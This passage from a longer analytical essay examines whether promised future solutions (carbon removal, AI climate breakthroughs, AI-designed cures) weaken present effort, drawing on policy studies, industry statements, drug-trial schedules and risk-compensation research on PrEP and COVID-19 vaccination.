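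Both groups can be right because they are answering different questions. An experiment can show that reading about carbon removal doesn't change voters' opinions, while a national plan still allows higher emissions because it assumes removal in 2060. The experiments have the advantage of a control group, however, whereas researchers can't observe what the European Union would have done if it had never heard of carbon removal.

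Case studies can at least trace how a promise enters policy. Markusson, Buck and colleagues, in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, bring together several from Europe:

- In Denmark, national climate policy gives a large role to biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil. The expected removal lets the country plan to keep its intensive livestock farming, although nobody knows whether biochar production can grow fast enough.
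- European Union rules allow some removals by forests and land to count against emissions from transport and other sectors.
- Petrochemical companies present carbon captured from the air as a future raw material for plastics. This makes continued production look compatible with climate goals, and draws attention away from the option of making less plastic.
- In Switzerland, officials rarely discuss which emissions are truly impossible to avoid, so industries have room to claim that theirs are.

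One forestry study found that more accurate measurements of forest carbon allowed landowners to sell more carbon credits, even though the trees were not absorbing any more carbon. Buyers could then use the extra credits to justify emissions elsewhere.

Markusson and colleagues conclude that promoting removal either reduces the pressure to cut emissions or creates a risk of doing so, which are very different findings. The Danish case shows that someone made a promise and that policymakers used it, but it does not show how many cows Danish farmers would have kept without biochar. Farmers have blocked livestock rules in many places for reasons unrelated to soil carbon. The cases therefore show how deterrence could happen and make it plausible that it does, but not how much effort has been lost.

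The authors would rather explain how to recognise and prevent deterrence than keep arguing that it exists. They note that officials have learned to acknowledge the risk without doing much about it, often by saying that the world needs "all the options". An official who says this would probably show no sign of moral hazard in a survey, yet might still approve a plan that relies heavily on carbon removal.

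### The case for pursuing removal anyway

The strongest critics of promised removal still want governments to develop it. Markusson and McLaren write that the world has little or no hope of reaching net zero (the point at which removals balance remaining emissions) without a significant amount of it. Some emissions, such as those from aviation, are very hard to eliminate. According to Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world*, scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C within about a decade, and returning to that level would require removing carbon dioxide on a large scale.

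Governments plan to remove far less carbon dioxide than would be needed to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) compared national plans with scenarios that achieve this. Baxter and Wilson (2026) report that the plans add up to 3.6 billion tonnes a year, while the scenarios require 8.8 billion by 2050. The world now removes about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it through forests and other uses of land. Newer methods, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, remove about 2 million tonnes.

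If forests and land could remove no more carbon than they do today, newer removal methods would have to grow by about 40% a year until 2050. Smith School's *Carbon dioxide removal will need to scale faster than solar* (2026) compares the overall growth required with the fastest energy transitions in history, including solar power.

This gap suggests that governments have neglected removal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are enthusiastically relying on it. But the gap could also arise if governments take their near-term emissions from scenarios with plenty of removal and leave the removal itself to others. If every government did this, the world would emit the extra carbon those scenarios allow without doing the removal meant to offset it.

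Fear of deterrence could widen the gap. Höglund and colleagues describe "removal deterrence", in which worries about moral hazard slow the development of removal while governments keep missing their targets for cutting emissions. The argument assumes that governments would not make deeper cuts even without the prospect of removal.

Jebari and colleagues propose judging whole packages of policies instead of asking whether one technology undermines another. A modeller could compare removal alone with removal plus a carbon tax, including how people and companies respond to each. Jebari and colleagues also suggest presenting geoengineering as a way to buy time for emission cuts, so that people do not see it as an alternative to those cuts. Markusson considers "buying time" one of the riskiest descriptions of removal, because it can make slow cuts sound acceptable. Researchers could settle part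 of this disagreement by testing how the officials who write climate plans respond to both descriptions.

Research can also show that a promise was unrealistic, as it did with ocean fertilisation. John Gribbin and the oceanographer John Martin proposed the method in 1988, and Martin reportedly joked that half a tanker of iron would be enough to start an ice age. More than a dozen field experiments then raised doubts about how much carbon the method would store and what harm it might do, and interest in it faded from major policy reports. According to Issues in Science and Technology, even among experts who favour using several kinds of removal, fewer than 10% now want to include ocean fertilisation.

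If opponents had kept the research in the laboratory, the early claims might have survived, and governments could then have relied on the method or tried it on a large scale during a crisis. The case is good evidence that field research need not lead to deployment and can stop people from relying on a bad idea.

The ocean iron case is weaker evidence that research reduces reliance on removal as a whole, because policymakers and funders moved their attention from ocean iron to other kinds of removal that looked more promising. McLaren and Markusson describe this pattern. They also argue that researchers have reasons to exaggerate at the start, since bold claims attract funding and media coverage. The correction may come many years later, after planners have already used the claim.

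### Separate targets for cuts and removals

The most common proposal for preventing deterrence is to set separate targets for emission cuts and removals. Many governments instead have a single "net" target, which they can meet with either.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and promises to reduce its net emissions to 40 million by 2040. It plans to cut 45 million tonnes and remove 15 million. By 2035, the cuts look likely to reach only 30 million. If the country has only a net target, the government can promise to remove 30 million tonnes instead of 15 million and claim to be on track. It would have to admit that it was missing its target for cuts if it had separate targets for cuts and removal.

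The country can still rely too much on removal when it sets separate targets. If it sets them at 45 million and 15 million and the removal fails, net emissions will be 55 million. To be safer, it has to plan for deeper cuts than it would need if all the removal worked. Separate targets show how much it is relying on removal, and stop the government from quietly replacing cuts with promised removal later.

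Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, conclude that removal could prolong the use of fossil fuels or help the world reach net zero sooner, depending on how governments design policy. They recommend separate but simultaneous requirements for emission cuts and near-term removals. This would give companies a reason to build removal plants now, so planners would learn sooner whether the technology works.

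The potential gain is large if governments treat removal as an addition to emission cuts. Grant and colleagues modelled a scenario in which governments cut emissions as though removal will never be available, then deploy it anyway. By 2100 they remove up to 700 to 800 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide, which lowers warming by up to 0.5°C. But they have to pay for very fast cuts first and for large-scale removal afterwards. A government that had already met its temperature goal through cuts might well decide not to pay for removal.

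Höglund and colleagues propose several other safeguards. Countries would plan for only a limited amount of removal and agree in advance which of them must pay to reverse any overshoot. Companies could use only permanent storage to offset fossil fuel emissions, because a forest can burn down and release its carbon within decades.

These rules leave some hard cases. At $200 a tonne, permanently removing the carbon dioxide from a litre of petrol would cost about 50 cents, roughly a quarter of the pump price in many European countries. Many drivers might pay that to keep their petrol cars. Höglund and colleagues object that this would slow the switch to electric cars, which use resources far more efficiently, and leave the world needlessly dependent on removal. But if the removal were real, permanent and already paid for, the drivers would not be relying on a promise. The case against them would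 then have to rest on the wasted resources and the air pollution from their cars.

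## AI as a promised climate solution

Promises that AI will help solve climate change are usually vaguer than plans for carbon removal, which planners can enter in a climate model as a number of tonnes. Company leaders make these promises in interviews and essays, often without saying how much carbon AI will save or when. The promises still matter if officials or investors accept them as a reason to burn more gas or postpone emission cuts.

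### What company leaders promise

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most advanced AI runs on. Ezra Klein of The New York Times interviewed him for a podcast in September 2026. Noah Gordon's Jacobin essay *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) quotes Huang as saying in the interview that in four or five years "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel". Huang added that the world has never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy, and that people who want to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI".

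According to Multiplayer.it, Jensen Huang compared AI to surgery, which has to hurt patients to save them. He complained that the United States had not built enough fossil fuel plants, and said there is too little sustainable energy to do without them for the next few years.

Two years earlier, Huang had sounded more confident that AI would offset its own electricity demand. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang sees possibilities in AI power use* (2024), he expected the offset to come from less waste on the power grid, better energy generation and better carbon capture.

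Part of Huang's case in 2026 is that AI's demand for power will bring investment in new energy sources, which does not require AI to invent anything. Demand helped make solar panels cheap, but it can only do the same for other clean technologies if data centres buy them, and many are buying gas. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) describes three gas-fired plants that the utility Entergy is building in Louisiana for a single Meta data centre. In Utah, Caterpillar is installing gas generators for another site with a capacity of 4 gigawatts, more than the city of Austin uses.

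Other leaders name particular inventions. Gordon lists several:

- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered whether AI might design a perfect battery.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes for carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat.
- The investor Reid Hoffman thinks AI could help the people who are building fusion power.
- Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, believes AI could improve the science of solar geoengineering.

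Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, goes further in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he includes "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expects to eventually become commonplace. He gives no date or method.

Gordon considers Huang's remarks a new form of climate obstruction, but concedes that people like Huang aren't necessarily dishonest and that nobody can fully describe a technology before its invention. He compares them to the economist William Nordhaus, who in 2013 assumed a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels. Nordhaus at least gave his backstop a price, so other economists could change that price and see how the recommended emission cuts changed, which nobody can do with Huang's promise.

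Some people who expect AI to solve climate change still argue for restraint. Amodei has called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" so that they can avoid a catastrophe and still develop AI that cures diseases and solves the climate crisis, according to *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026). Friedman, a critic, writes in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (2026) that for true believers no price in dollars or carbon is too high. Neither Huang nor Altman goes that far in the statements above.

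### When optimism becomes an argument for delay

William Lamb and colleagues classified the arguments that people use to put off climate action in *Discourses of climate delay* (2020). They were interested in people who accept that climate change is real and caused by humans but who justify doing little about it. They found twelve such arguments and sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Underlying claim | Arguments |
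|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Somebody else should act first | Consumers are to blame; other countries emit more; others will take advantage if we cut |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Disruptive change is unnecessary | Technological optimism; fossil fuels are part of the solution; ambitious targets are action enough; only voluntary measures are acceptable |
| Emphasise the downsides | Action will do more harm than good | Policies must be perfect first; cuts threaten prosperity; cuts hurt the poor |
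| Surrender | Success is impossible | Society cannot change enough; it is already too late |

Technological optimism is the argument that people should rely on technical progress because it will bring large emission cuts in the future. Lamb and colleagues accept that people can make delay arguments in good faith and that many contain some truth. Solar power, for example, did become much cheaper. Optimism about technology becomes an argument for delay when someone uses it to justify weaker action now.

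Huang's remarks fit the category best. He promises a cleaner future through AI and accepts more fossil fuel use until then. He also comes close to arguing that fossil fuels are part of the solution, since he treats them as a necessary step toward sustainable energy. But he gives a second reason for burning them, the shortage of clean power. If he is right about the shortage, data centres would need gas for now even if AI never helped the climate.

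In his essay, Altman is optimistic about technology and calls for much more energy and many more chips so that AI becomes cheap enough for everyone. He does not argue for smaller emissions cuts, and a reader could agree with the whole essay and still want a carbon tax. The essay would become an argument for delay if someone quoted it to oppose such a tax.

Google has claimed that AI could reduce global greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. The claim relies on wider use of proven applications, so it could support more effort now, such as installing better controls in factories. It could also be used to argue against limits on data centres. Joshi found that Google repeated the figure in April 2025 in a policy roadmap aimed at the European Union, which regulates its industry.

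Schmidt's bet on AI is both optimistic and resigned, because he thinks the world will miss its climate goals anyway. Joshi calls this "tactical fatalism" and gives other examples, including the chief executive of Crusoe, a data centre developer that is working with Google on a gas plant of nearly a gigawatt in Texas. A company that sells such projects stands to gain if people believe the goals are out of reach.

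Classifying a statement as a delay argument does not show that it changed any law or investment.

### How well companies support their claims

Joshi's report for the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, published in February 2026, examined the evidence behind such promises. He collected the most prominent public claims by institutions that an AI technology would materially benefit the climate, and recorded the kind of AI involved and the evidence given for each. According to CAAD's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate did not cite any*, there were 154 claims, from companies such as Google and Microsoft and from institutions such as the International Energy Agency (IEA).

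Only 26% of the claims (about 40) cited published academic research, and 36% (about 55) cited no evidence. The rest relied on weaker sources, such as company websites.

Google's claim of 5% to 10% shows how a number from a weak source can become widely accepted. Joshi traced its references to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated the figure from its experience with clients. Before Joshi traced it, the figure had appeared in Fortune and in published papers.

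Most of the claims concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, meaning older systems that do one task, such as classifying images or forecasting demand. Generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators, uses far more power. In scenarios for 2030 by the energy company Schneider Electric, it uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI. Joshi found no example of a consumer chatbot producing a large and verifiable cut in emissions.

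This distinction weakens a common defence of data centres. Suppose a narrow forecasting system saves 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide while its power use emits 1 tonne, and a chatbot emits 8 tonnes and saves nothing. A company running both can say that AI saves a net 1 tonne, but the forecasting system alone would have saved a net 9. David Rolnick, a co-founder of Climate Change AI, makes the same complaint about the industry that Marcus made about Schmidt.

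The findings have limits. Environmental organisations that campaign against fossil fuels, including Friends of the Earth U.S. and Stand.earth, commissioned the report. Joshi chose prominent claims, so the percentages may not hold for less prominent ones. CAAD, one of the sponsors, says that 74% of the claims are "unproven". That goes too far, because a company can measure a real saving in its own buildings without publishing a paper, and a published paper can be wrong. *NEW REPORT* explains that Joshi put the raw data online, so a sceptic can reclassify the claims.

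The report also provides little evidence about superintelligence. A lack of savings from today's chatbots does not rule out a much more capable general system inventing cheap carbon removal. Some company spending on chatbots may help develop such a system, so the two kinds of AI are harder to separate over the long run. But anyone who defends today's emissions by appealing to such a system is relying on a speculative breakthrough, and the savings from better building controls are not evidence that it will happen.

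### How much carbon AI might save

Two estimates from 2025 are more careful than Google's. The IEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy, looked at AI applications that already exist, such as systems that run factories and buildings more efficiently. A group led by the economist Nicholas Stern at the London School of Economics considered electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. The table gives their figures for 2035, in billions of tonnes a year. The IEA counts carbon dioxide, while Stern's group also counts other greenhouse gases.

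| Estimate | Possible saving | Added or remaining emissions from computing |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 (all data centres) |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2 to 5.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 (AI) |

The savings exceed both estimates of data centre emissions. But the IEA assumed that companies would adopt the applications widely, and it saw no momentum at the time that would ensure this. Companies would need to achieve about a fifth of the savings to offset the lower estimate and more than a third to offset the higher one. The IEA expects the savings to exceed the added emissions even if cheaper energy leads people to use more of it, but only if governments create the right conditions.

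Stern's group makes stronger assumptions about how people will behave. Much of the difference between its low and high figures comes from food, where AI would help make substitutes for meat and dairy cheaper and better, but shoppers would still have to buy them. AI would also help operators get more electricity from wind and solar plants, which is closer to what existing systems do.

Joshi objects that the IEA report's reviewers included employees of Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. That is a reason to check the report's assumptions, although reviewers do not write the conclusions. Gordon, a critic of the industry, describes Stern's group as economists without conflicts of interest.

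Even the IEA's full saving would justify only a small reduction in other efforts, because it amounts to roughly 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035. Hattiangadi and colleagues write that the world must cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before 2030 to have even a slim chance of avoiding a climate catastrophe. A government that gave the IEA's saving a 50% chance would expect a cut of about 2.5% on average, five years too late for that goal.

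The saving also depends on people acting now to install sensors, share data, train staff and change the rules for power grids. A government that did less because it expected the IEA's 5% saving would make that saving less likely. Hoping that superintelligence will later invent a remedy requires no such effort.

The investor Andrew Beebe makes a more optimistic case in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). He acknowledges that four American technology companies are on course to spend $745 billion on data centres in 2026, up from more than $420 billion in 2025, and that data centres will use 3% to 5% of the world's electricity by 2030. He also notes that Google's emissions have risen sharply, although he thinks Google has worked harder than its peers to find clean power.

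Beebe cites, as one example of a benefit, a trial that Google ran in 2024 on 2,400 transatlantic American Airlines flights. The 17-week trial concerned contrails, the clouds that form behind aircraft and can trap heat. A trial on real flights is much better evidence than an extrapolation from a consultant's clients. But predicting contrails is a narrow task, so the trial supports more investment in such tools and does not show that more chatbots would help the climate. Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, also argued in a podcast interview with the journalist Robinson Meyer that AI is a net good for the climate.

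### What it would cost to wait for AI

Samuel Dotson of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (2026) against waiting, even if AI eventually delivers a breakthrough. Dotson compares a future in which US emissions start falling quickly now and reach zero in 2050 with one in which they fall sharply only after a later breakthrough. The second path releases more than four times as much carbon dioxide.

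Dotson calls the scenarios stylised, and the factor of four depends heavily on their shape. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero over 25 years, the total would equal 12.5 years of current emissions. Keeping emissions flat for all 25 years would only double that. A factor of four requires either early cuts steeper than a straight line or a wait that lasts well beyond 2050.

A shorter wait is a fairer test of the optimists' view. Suppose a country can reach zero emissions in 25 years with existing technology, and that in ten years AI may allow it to cut emissions by 10% of today's level each year. The country can start now and speed up if AI helps, or keep its emissions flat for ten years and then start. The table shows its total emissions in each case, measured in years of current emissions.

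| Choice | AI helps from year ten | AI does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Start cutting now | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| Wait ten years | 15.0 | 22.5 |

Waiting raises total emissions by about half if AI succeeds and by 80% if it fails. Waiting could still be cheaper, since the country would avoid spending money on today's technology, but the optimists would have to show that the savings exceed the damage from the extra emissions.

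Dotson also doubts that the world needs a breakthrough, because solar panels and wind turbines already work and the main obstacles are fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will. But those obstacles depend partly on what the technology costs. Dotson credits falling costs with making renewable energy one of the fastest-growing energy sources. If AI made clean technology even cheaper, fewer voters and companies would have a reason to oppose it.

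Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that even if artificial general intelligence could solve the climate crisis, there is little reason to expect it in time, because nobody has a precise plan for building it. They call the expectation that it will come soon baseless, which is too strong. AI has already solved mathematical problems that people could not, and companies have often improved their systems without knowing in advance which method would work. But the timing remains uncertain, and replacing power plants would take years after any discovery.

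### Extra emissions and abandoned cuts

AI can raise emissions because data centres use power, and because people cut emissions less when they expect AI to help. Critics often mention both effects together, but only the second is deterrence.

Suppose a state plans to reduce the emissions from its power supply and buildings from 20 million tonnes a year to 15 million by 2030. Three things then go wrong:

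1. The local utility builds gas plants for new data centres, which adds 4 million tonnes.
2. Data centre companies buy the batteries that the utility needed to replace a coal plant. The coal plant stays open, which adds 2 million tonnes.
3. Officials cancel a home insulation programme because they expect AI to make buildings efficient anyway, which adds 1 million tonnes.

The state emits 22 million tonnes and misses its goal by 7 million. AI caused the whole gap, but the hope that AI will help the climate caused only 1 million tonnes of it, through the cancelled programme. The other 6 million would be emitted even if everyone in the state thought AI was useless for the climate.

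Joshi describes real examples of the first two. Utilities are building new gas plants and keeping old coal plants open to supply data centres. The data centre boom also draws finance, batteries, wind turbines and solar panels away from other uses. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the IEA expects their consumption to double by 2030. The IEA's very uncertain estimate is that AI accounted for only about 15% of data centres' electricity use in 2024, but AI is driving much of the growth.

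The two effects can overlap when a government decides whether to allow a gas plant. The plant would produce emissions, but refusing permission is a form of present effort, and a regulator who would normally refuse might approve the plant after hearing that AI will offset its emissions later. Dotson thinks the industry's supporters use the promise in this way. Showing that it worked would require evidence that the regulator would otherwise have refused, because jobs, tax revenue and competition with China could each be enough to win approval.

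If Huang is right that clean power is too scarce, the only way to avoid the emissions from gas is to build fewer data centres. The Union of Concerned Scientists modelled how the United States could meet the new demand from data centres. Under current policies, gas would supply most of it. With stronger clean energy policies, wind, solar and other clean sources could supply most of it, even if many data centres were built. The group campaigns for such policies, but if its model is roughly right, much of the extra gas use is a political choice.

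Politics may also explain why technology leaders speak more favourably about fossil fuels. *Nvidia CEO Praises Trump Energy Chief* (Takver, 2025) describes the industry's shift from supporting clean energy towards promoting gas and nuclear power. A critic it quotes attributes the position of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, partly to the Trump administration's plan to clear the way for data centres that run on fossil fuels. A chief executive who wants a government's help has a reason to praise its energy policy, whatever AI might do for the climate.

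### Why companies and governments miss their targets

Joshi compared the emissions of four large technology companies with their own climate targets. Most were moving away from their targets, even after he allowed for the renewable energy certificates and contracts that companies use to lower their reported emissions.

Companies and officials have blamed the demand for electricity. Google's 2024 environmental report, as quoted by Davis and Stoneman, in *The Energized Enclosure of AI*, warns that AI's growing need for energy may make it hard to reduce emissions. Joshi gives similar examples from public bodies and utilities:

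- Utilities in the United States cite demand from data centres as a key reason for missing targets and extending the lives of coal plants.
- Australia's Climate Change Authority, an independent adviser to the government, weakened the targets it recommended for 2035 partly because of data centre growth.
- In Ireland, the researcher Hannah Daly concluded that the expansion of data centres puts the country's carbon budgets at material risk.

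These explanations are evidence only of the first effect, that AI makes targets harder to meet. None of them includes the claim that a smaller effort is acceptable because AI will solve the problem later.

A company that misses its climate target may not give the whole reason. It has little to gain from admitting that it relied on a future invention, while citing rising demand makes it sound successful. It can also use the promise that AI will help the climate to soften criticism after the decision. Joshi found that most sustainability reports from the main technology companies prominently feature AI that benefits the climate, often with long lists of examples. These reports show that companies publicise the promise, but they cannot show how much the companies would have emitted without it.

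Better evidence could come from the calculations behind an emissions target. For example, a ministry might expect existing policies to cut emissions by 40% by 2035 and AI to cut them by another 5 percentage points. If it keeps the policies and aims for 45%, expecting help from AI has not reduced its effort. If it keeps its target at 40% and drops a fuel standard that would have supplied five of those points, it is relying on AI in place of a policy. Researchers who had both versions of the plan could measure the substitution in tonnes and check whether the ministry had a good source for its AI estimate.

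## Biosecurity and the hope of AI-made cures

AI company leaders make bolder promises about medicine than about the climate, and they are more willing to give dates. A health ministry that believed them might let its stock of masks run down or stop paying for spare vaccine factories.

### Promises to cure disease

The most detailed forecast comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2024), who expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of its arrival. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes powerful AI as something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could exist as early as 2026 but might take much longer. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the advances Amodei imagines, including preventing and treating nearly all infectious diseases and eliminating most cancers.

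Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts they could make them a hundred times as fast, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

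He calls all this guesswork and doesn't use it to argue for less caution. The essay describes the risks of AI as the only obstacle to this future.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been less precise. In a television interview in April 2025, he said that AI might help to cure all disease one day, and VentureBeat reports that he thought it could shorten drug development from a decade to weeks. By contrast, Amodei's figure for developing a very effective drug is about a year. Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) gives a timeline in its title, but the article says only that this is possible. By June 2026 Hassabis was making the broader claim that artificial general intelligence could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

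These forecasts are mostly about known diseases. A pandemic may come from a new germ, and if a cure arrives a year late, most of the people it could have saved will already have died.

### From a new vaccine to a protected population

Inventing a vaccine or drug is only one part of stopping a pandemic. AI could help with every part, but each part also needs things AI does not supply.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What else it needs |
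|---|---|---|
| Invent a vaccine or drug | Choosing a target, designing molecules | Experiments on cells and animals |
| Test it | Finding volunteers, analysing results | Patients, time for side effects to appear, a regulator's approval |
| Make it | Improving production methods | Factories, raw materials, trained staff |
| Distribute it | Planning deliveries | Clinics, refrigerators, health workers, public trust |
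| Detect and block infection beforehand | Spotting unusual patterns in test results | Samples, laboratories, masks, clean indoor air, laws on dangerous materials |

COVID-19 vaccines based on mRNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, won approval in nine months. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved them in about two. Suppose making and delivering enough doses takes another 12 months, for a total of 21. Approval after two months would shorten the total to 14 months. If a government had also built enough factories beforehand to halve the time for production and delivery, the total would fall to eight. The factories would save six months, almost as many as the seven saved by faster approval.

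Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. This fits the statistics, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. But a stronger effect does not make rare side effects easier to find. If 30,000 people take a vaccine and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be about 95% confident that the reaction affects fewer than one person in 10,000. A trial of a few hundred people could not show this, however well the vaccine worked.

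Clean air and masks help against airborne germs even before anyone has identified the germ. If an outbreak starts with 100 people, each infected person infects three others within five days, and nothing slows the spread, about 53 million people will catch the disease in the round of infections 60 days later. If masks and better ventilation prevent 40% of infections, each person infects 1.8 others, and the same round has about 116,000 cases. The example ignores immunity and changes in behaviour, but it shows why a vaccine that AI helped to deliver in 60 days would be much more useful if earlier preparation had slowed the outbreak.

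Preparing now to slow an outbreak therefore makes a fast cure more valuable, so the prospect of such a cure is a reason to prepare. Slowing the outbreak would be unnecessary only if the cure reached people within days.

### The slow part of an AI-designed drug

Rentosertib shows how long a drug can take after AI has helped to find it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov says the company can go from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

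Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval, had received a dose. The company's schedule, as Proffitt reports it, puts approval about four years after that:

| Stage | Planned end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 months |
| Treat the last patients for 52 weeks and report first results | December 2029 | 13 months |
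| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Wait for the regulator's decision | September 2030 | 6 months |

Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so the drug would reach patients almost 11 years later. Even if the search for a candidate took the full 18 months, an AI that did it instantly would shorten the process by only 14%.

Enrolment takes more than half of the Phase 3 schedule. AI could search medical records for suitable patients, and the company could open more than the roughly 50 sites it plans, but extra sites need money and hospital staff. Half of patients with this disease die within about two to four years of diagnosis. On those figures, at least half of the people diagnosed in September 2026 will have died by the planned approval date.

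The drug could also fail. In an earlier trial, Insilico Medicine (2026) found that patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. The new trial will test whether the drug still helps after a year. *AI Meets IPF*, an article about the earlier trial, says AI drug discovery has not yet had its first major success.

Rentosertib is a better guide to developing treatments for chronic diseases than for pandemics. In a pandemic, a vaccine trial can produce results within months because many participants are exposed to the disease and governments will pay for more trial sites. But the trial still needs hospitals and staff.

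### When stronger AI calls for more preparation

AI may help attackers before it helps defenders, because an attacker can skip most of the steps in the table. Someone who wants to spread a disease doesn't need a regulator's approval or a factory that can supply a whole country. If an AI system makes it easier to design both germs and vaccines, the attacker can use the new knowledge at once, while the defender has to wait for trials and production.

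In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stronger safeguards for new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Neither company had shown that a novice could succeed. An attacker still needs materials and practical laboratory skill, and companies can give defenders access to a new model first. But concern about such misuse is one reason Coefficient Giving has increased its biosecurity grants.

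A small rise in danger can outweigh the prospect of a cure. In the earlier calculation, a 5% yearly chance of a complete solution lowered the value of a five-year stock of masks by 11%. If AI also makes a pandemic 50% more likely during those five years, the masks are worth about a third more than they would be without AI. Even a 15% increase would more than offset the 11% loss.

### Do protected people take more risks?

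Risk compensation means taking more risks because one feels safer. Medical researchers have studied it closely in people who take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that prevents HIV infection.

*Oral pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) to prevent HIV* (O Murchu, Marshall et al., 2022) combined 15 randomised trials with about 25,000 participants. Among men who have sex with men, PrEP reduced new HIV infections by 75%, from about 40 to 10 per 1,000 people a year. The review found no evidence that people took more risks or caught other sexually transmitted infections more often. In most of these trials, however, participants did not know whether they were taking PrEP or a placebo, so they had less reason to relax their precautions.

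Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection*, reviewed 17 studies in which people knew they were taking PrEP. The odds of rectal chlamydia were 59% higher with PrEP. The odds of any of the infections studied were 24% higher, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance, and 47% higher in studies that finished in 2016 or later. Most studies also found signs of more sex without condoms. None found a significant rise in the share of men who had sex without condoms, which suggests that the increase came mainly from men who were already doing so. Most of the studies compared the same men before and after they started PrEP, so a general rise in infections could explain part of the result.

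An English trial tested whether riskier behaviour would cancel out the benefit of PrEP. *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* reports that 544 men received PrEP either immediately or after a year, and knew which group they were in. More of the men who started immediately reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners. Yet their rate of HIV infection was 86% lower, a figure that includes the effect of any change in behaviour. The benefit was so clear that the trial's steering committee recommended offering PrEP early to the men who were still waiting.

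Behaviour would have to become much riskier to cancel out PrEP's protection against HIV. If a drug lowers the risk from each exposure by 75%, a user would have to be exposed four times as often to be as likely to catch HIV as before. But PrEP does not protect against other infections, so the extra chlamydia is still a harm.

More recent studies give mixed results:

- In Los Angeles, young Black and Hispanic men had about 2.5 more partners without condoms per six months while taking PrEP. *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* found no rise in those two infections, possibly because the men also had more frequent tests and could get treatment sooner.
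- In Senegal, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, randomly chose which women would get an early referral for PrEP. The referral raised the share who reported using condoms with all of their last three clients by 11 percentage points. Only 308 of the 500 women were in the final analysis, and some may have overstated their condom use.

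The evidence on vaccination is less consistent. Goldszmidt, Petherick and colleagues (2021), in *Protective Behaviors Against COVID-19 by Individual Vaccination Status in 12 Countries*, note that fears of riskier behaviour after vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, proved unfounded. For COVID-19, *Does COVID-19 vaccination affect risk perception and adherence to preventive behaviors?* (2025) reviewed ten studies and found that most vaccinated people kept up their precautions. Between 62% and 78% kept wearing masks as before. In one study, though, handwashing fell by 15% and distancing by 22%, while use of public transport rose by 18%.

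People who had received booster doses were more careful than others, but this does not show that boosters make people careful, since cautious people are more likely to get them. The review also did not calculate whether the vaccines' protection outweighed the extra contacts.

*COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* found that getting a vaccine made little difference to a person's behaviour overall, but people took more risks as vaccination rates rose around them, even after the researchers adjusted for changes in government rules. Something similar may have happened with PrEP in Australia. aidsmap's *Gay men get less HIV but more STIs after starting PrEP* reports that sex without condoms became more common there after PrEP arrived, even among men who were not taking it.

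### Relaxing before the protection arrives

If all these people did relax, it was because of a drug or vaccine that already existed. Even the unvaccinated British and the Australian men not taking PrEP were somewhat safer, because fewer people around them were likely to infect them, so part of their response was justified substitution.

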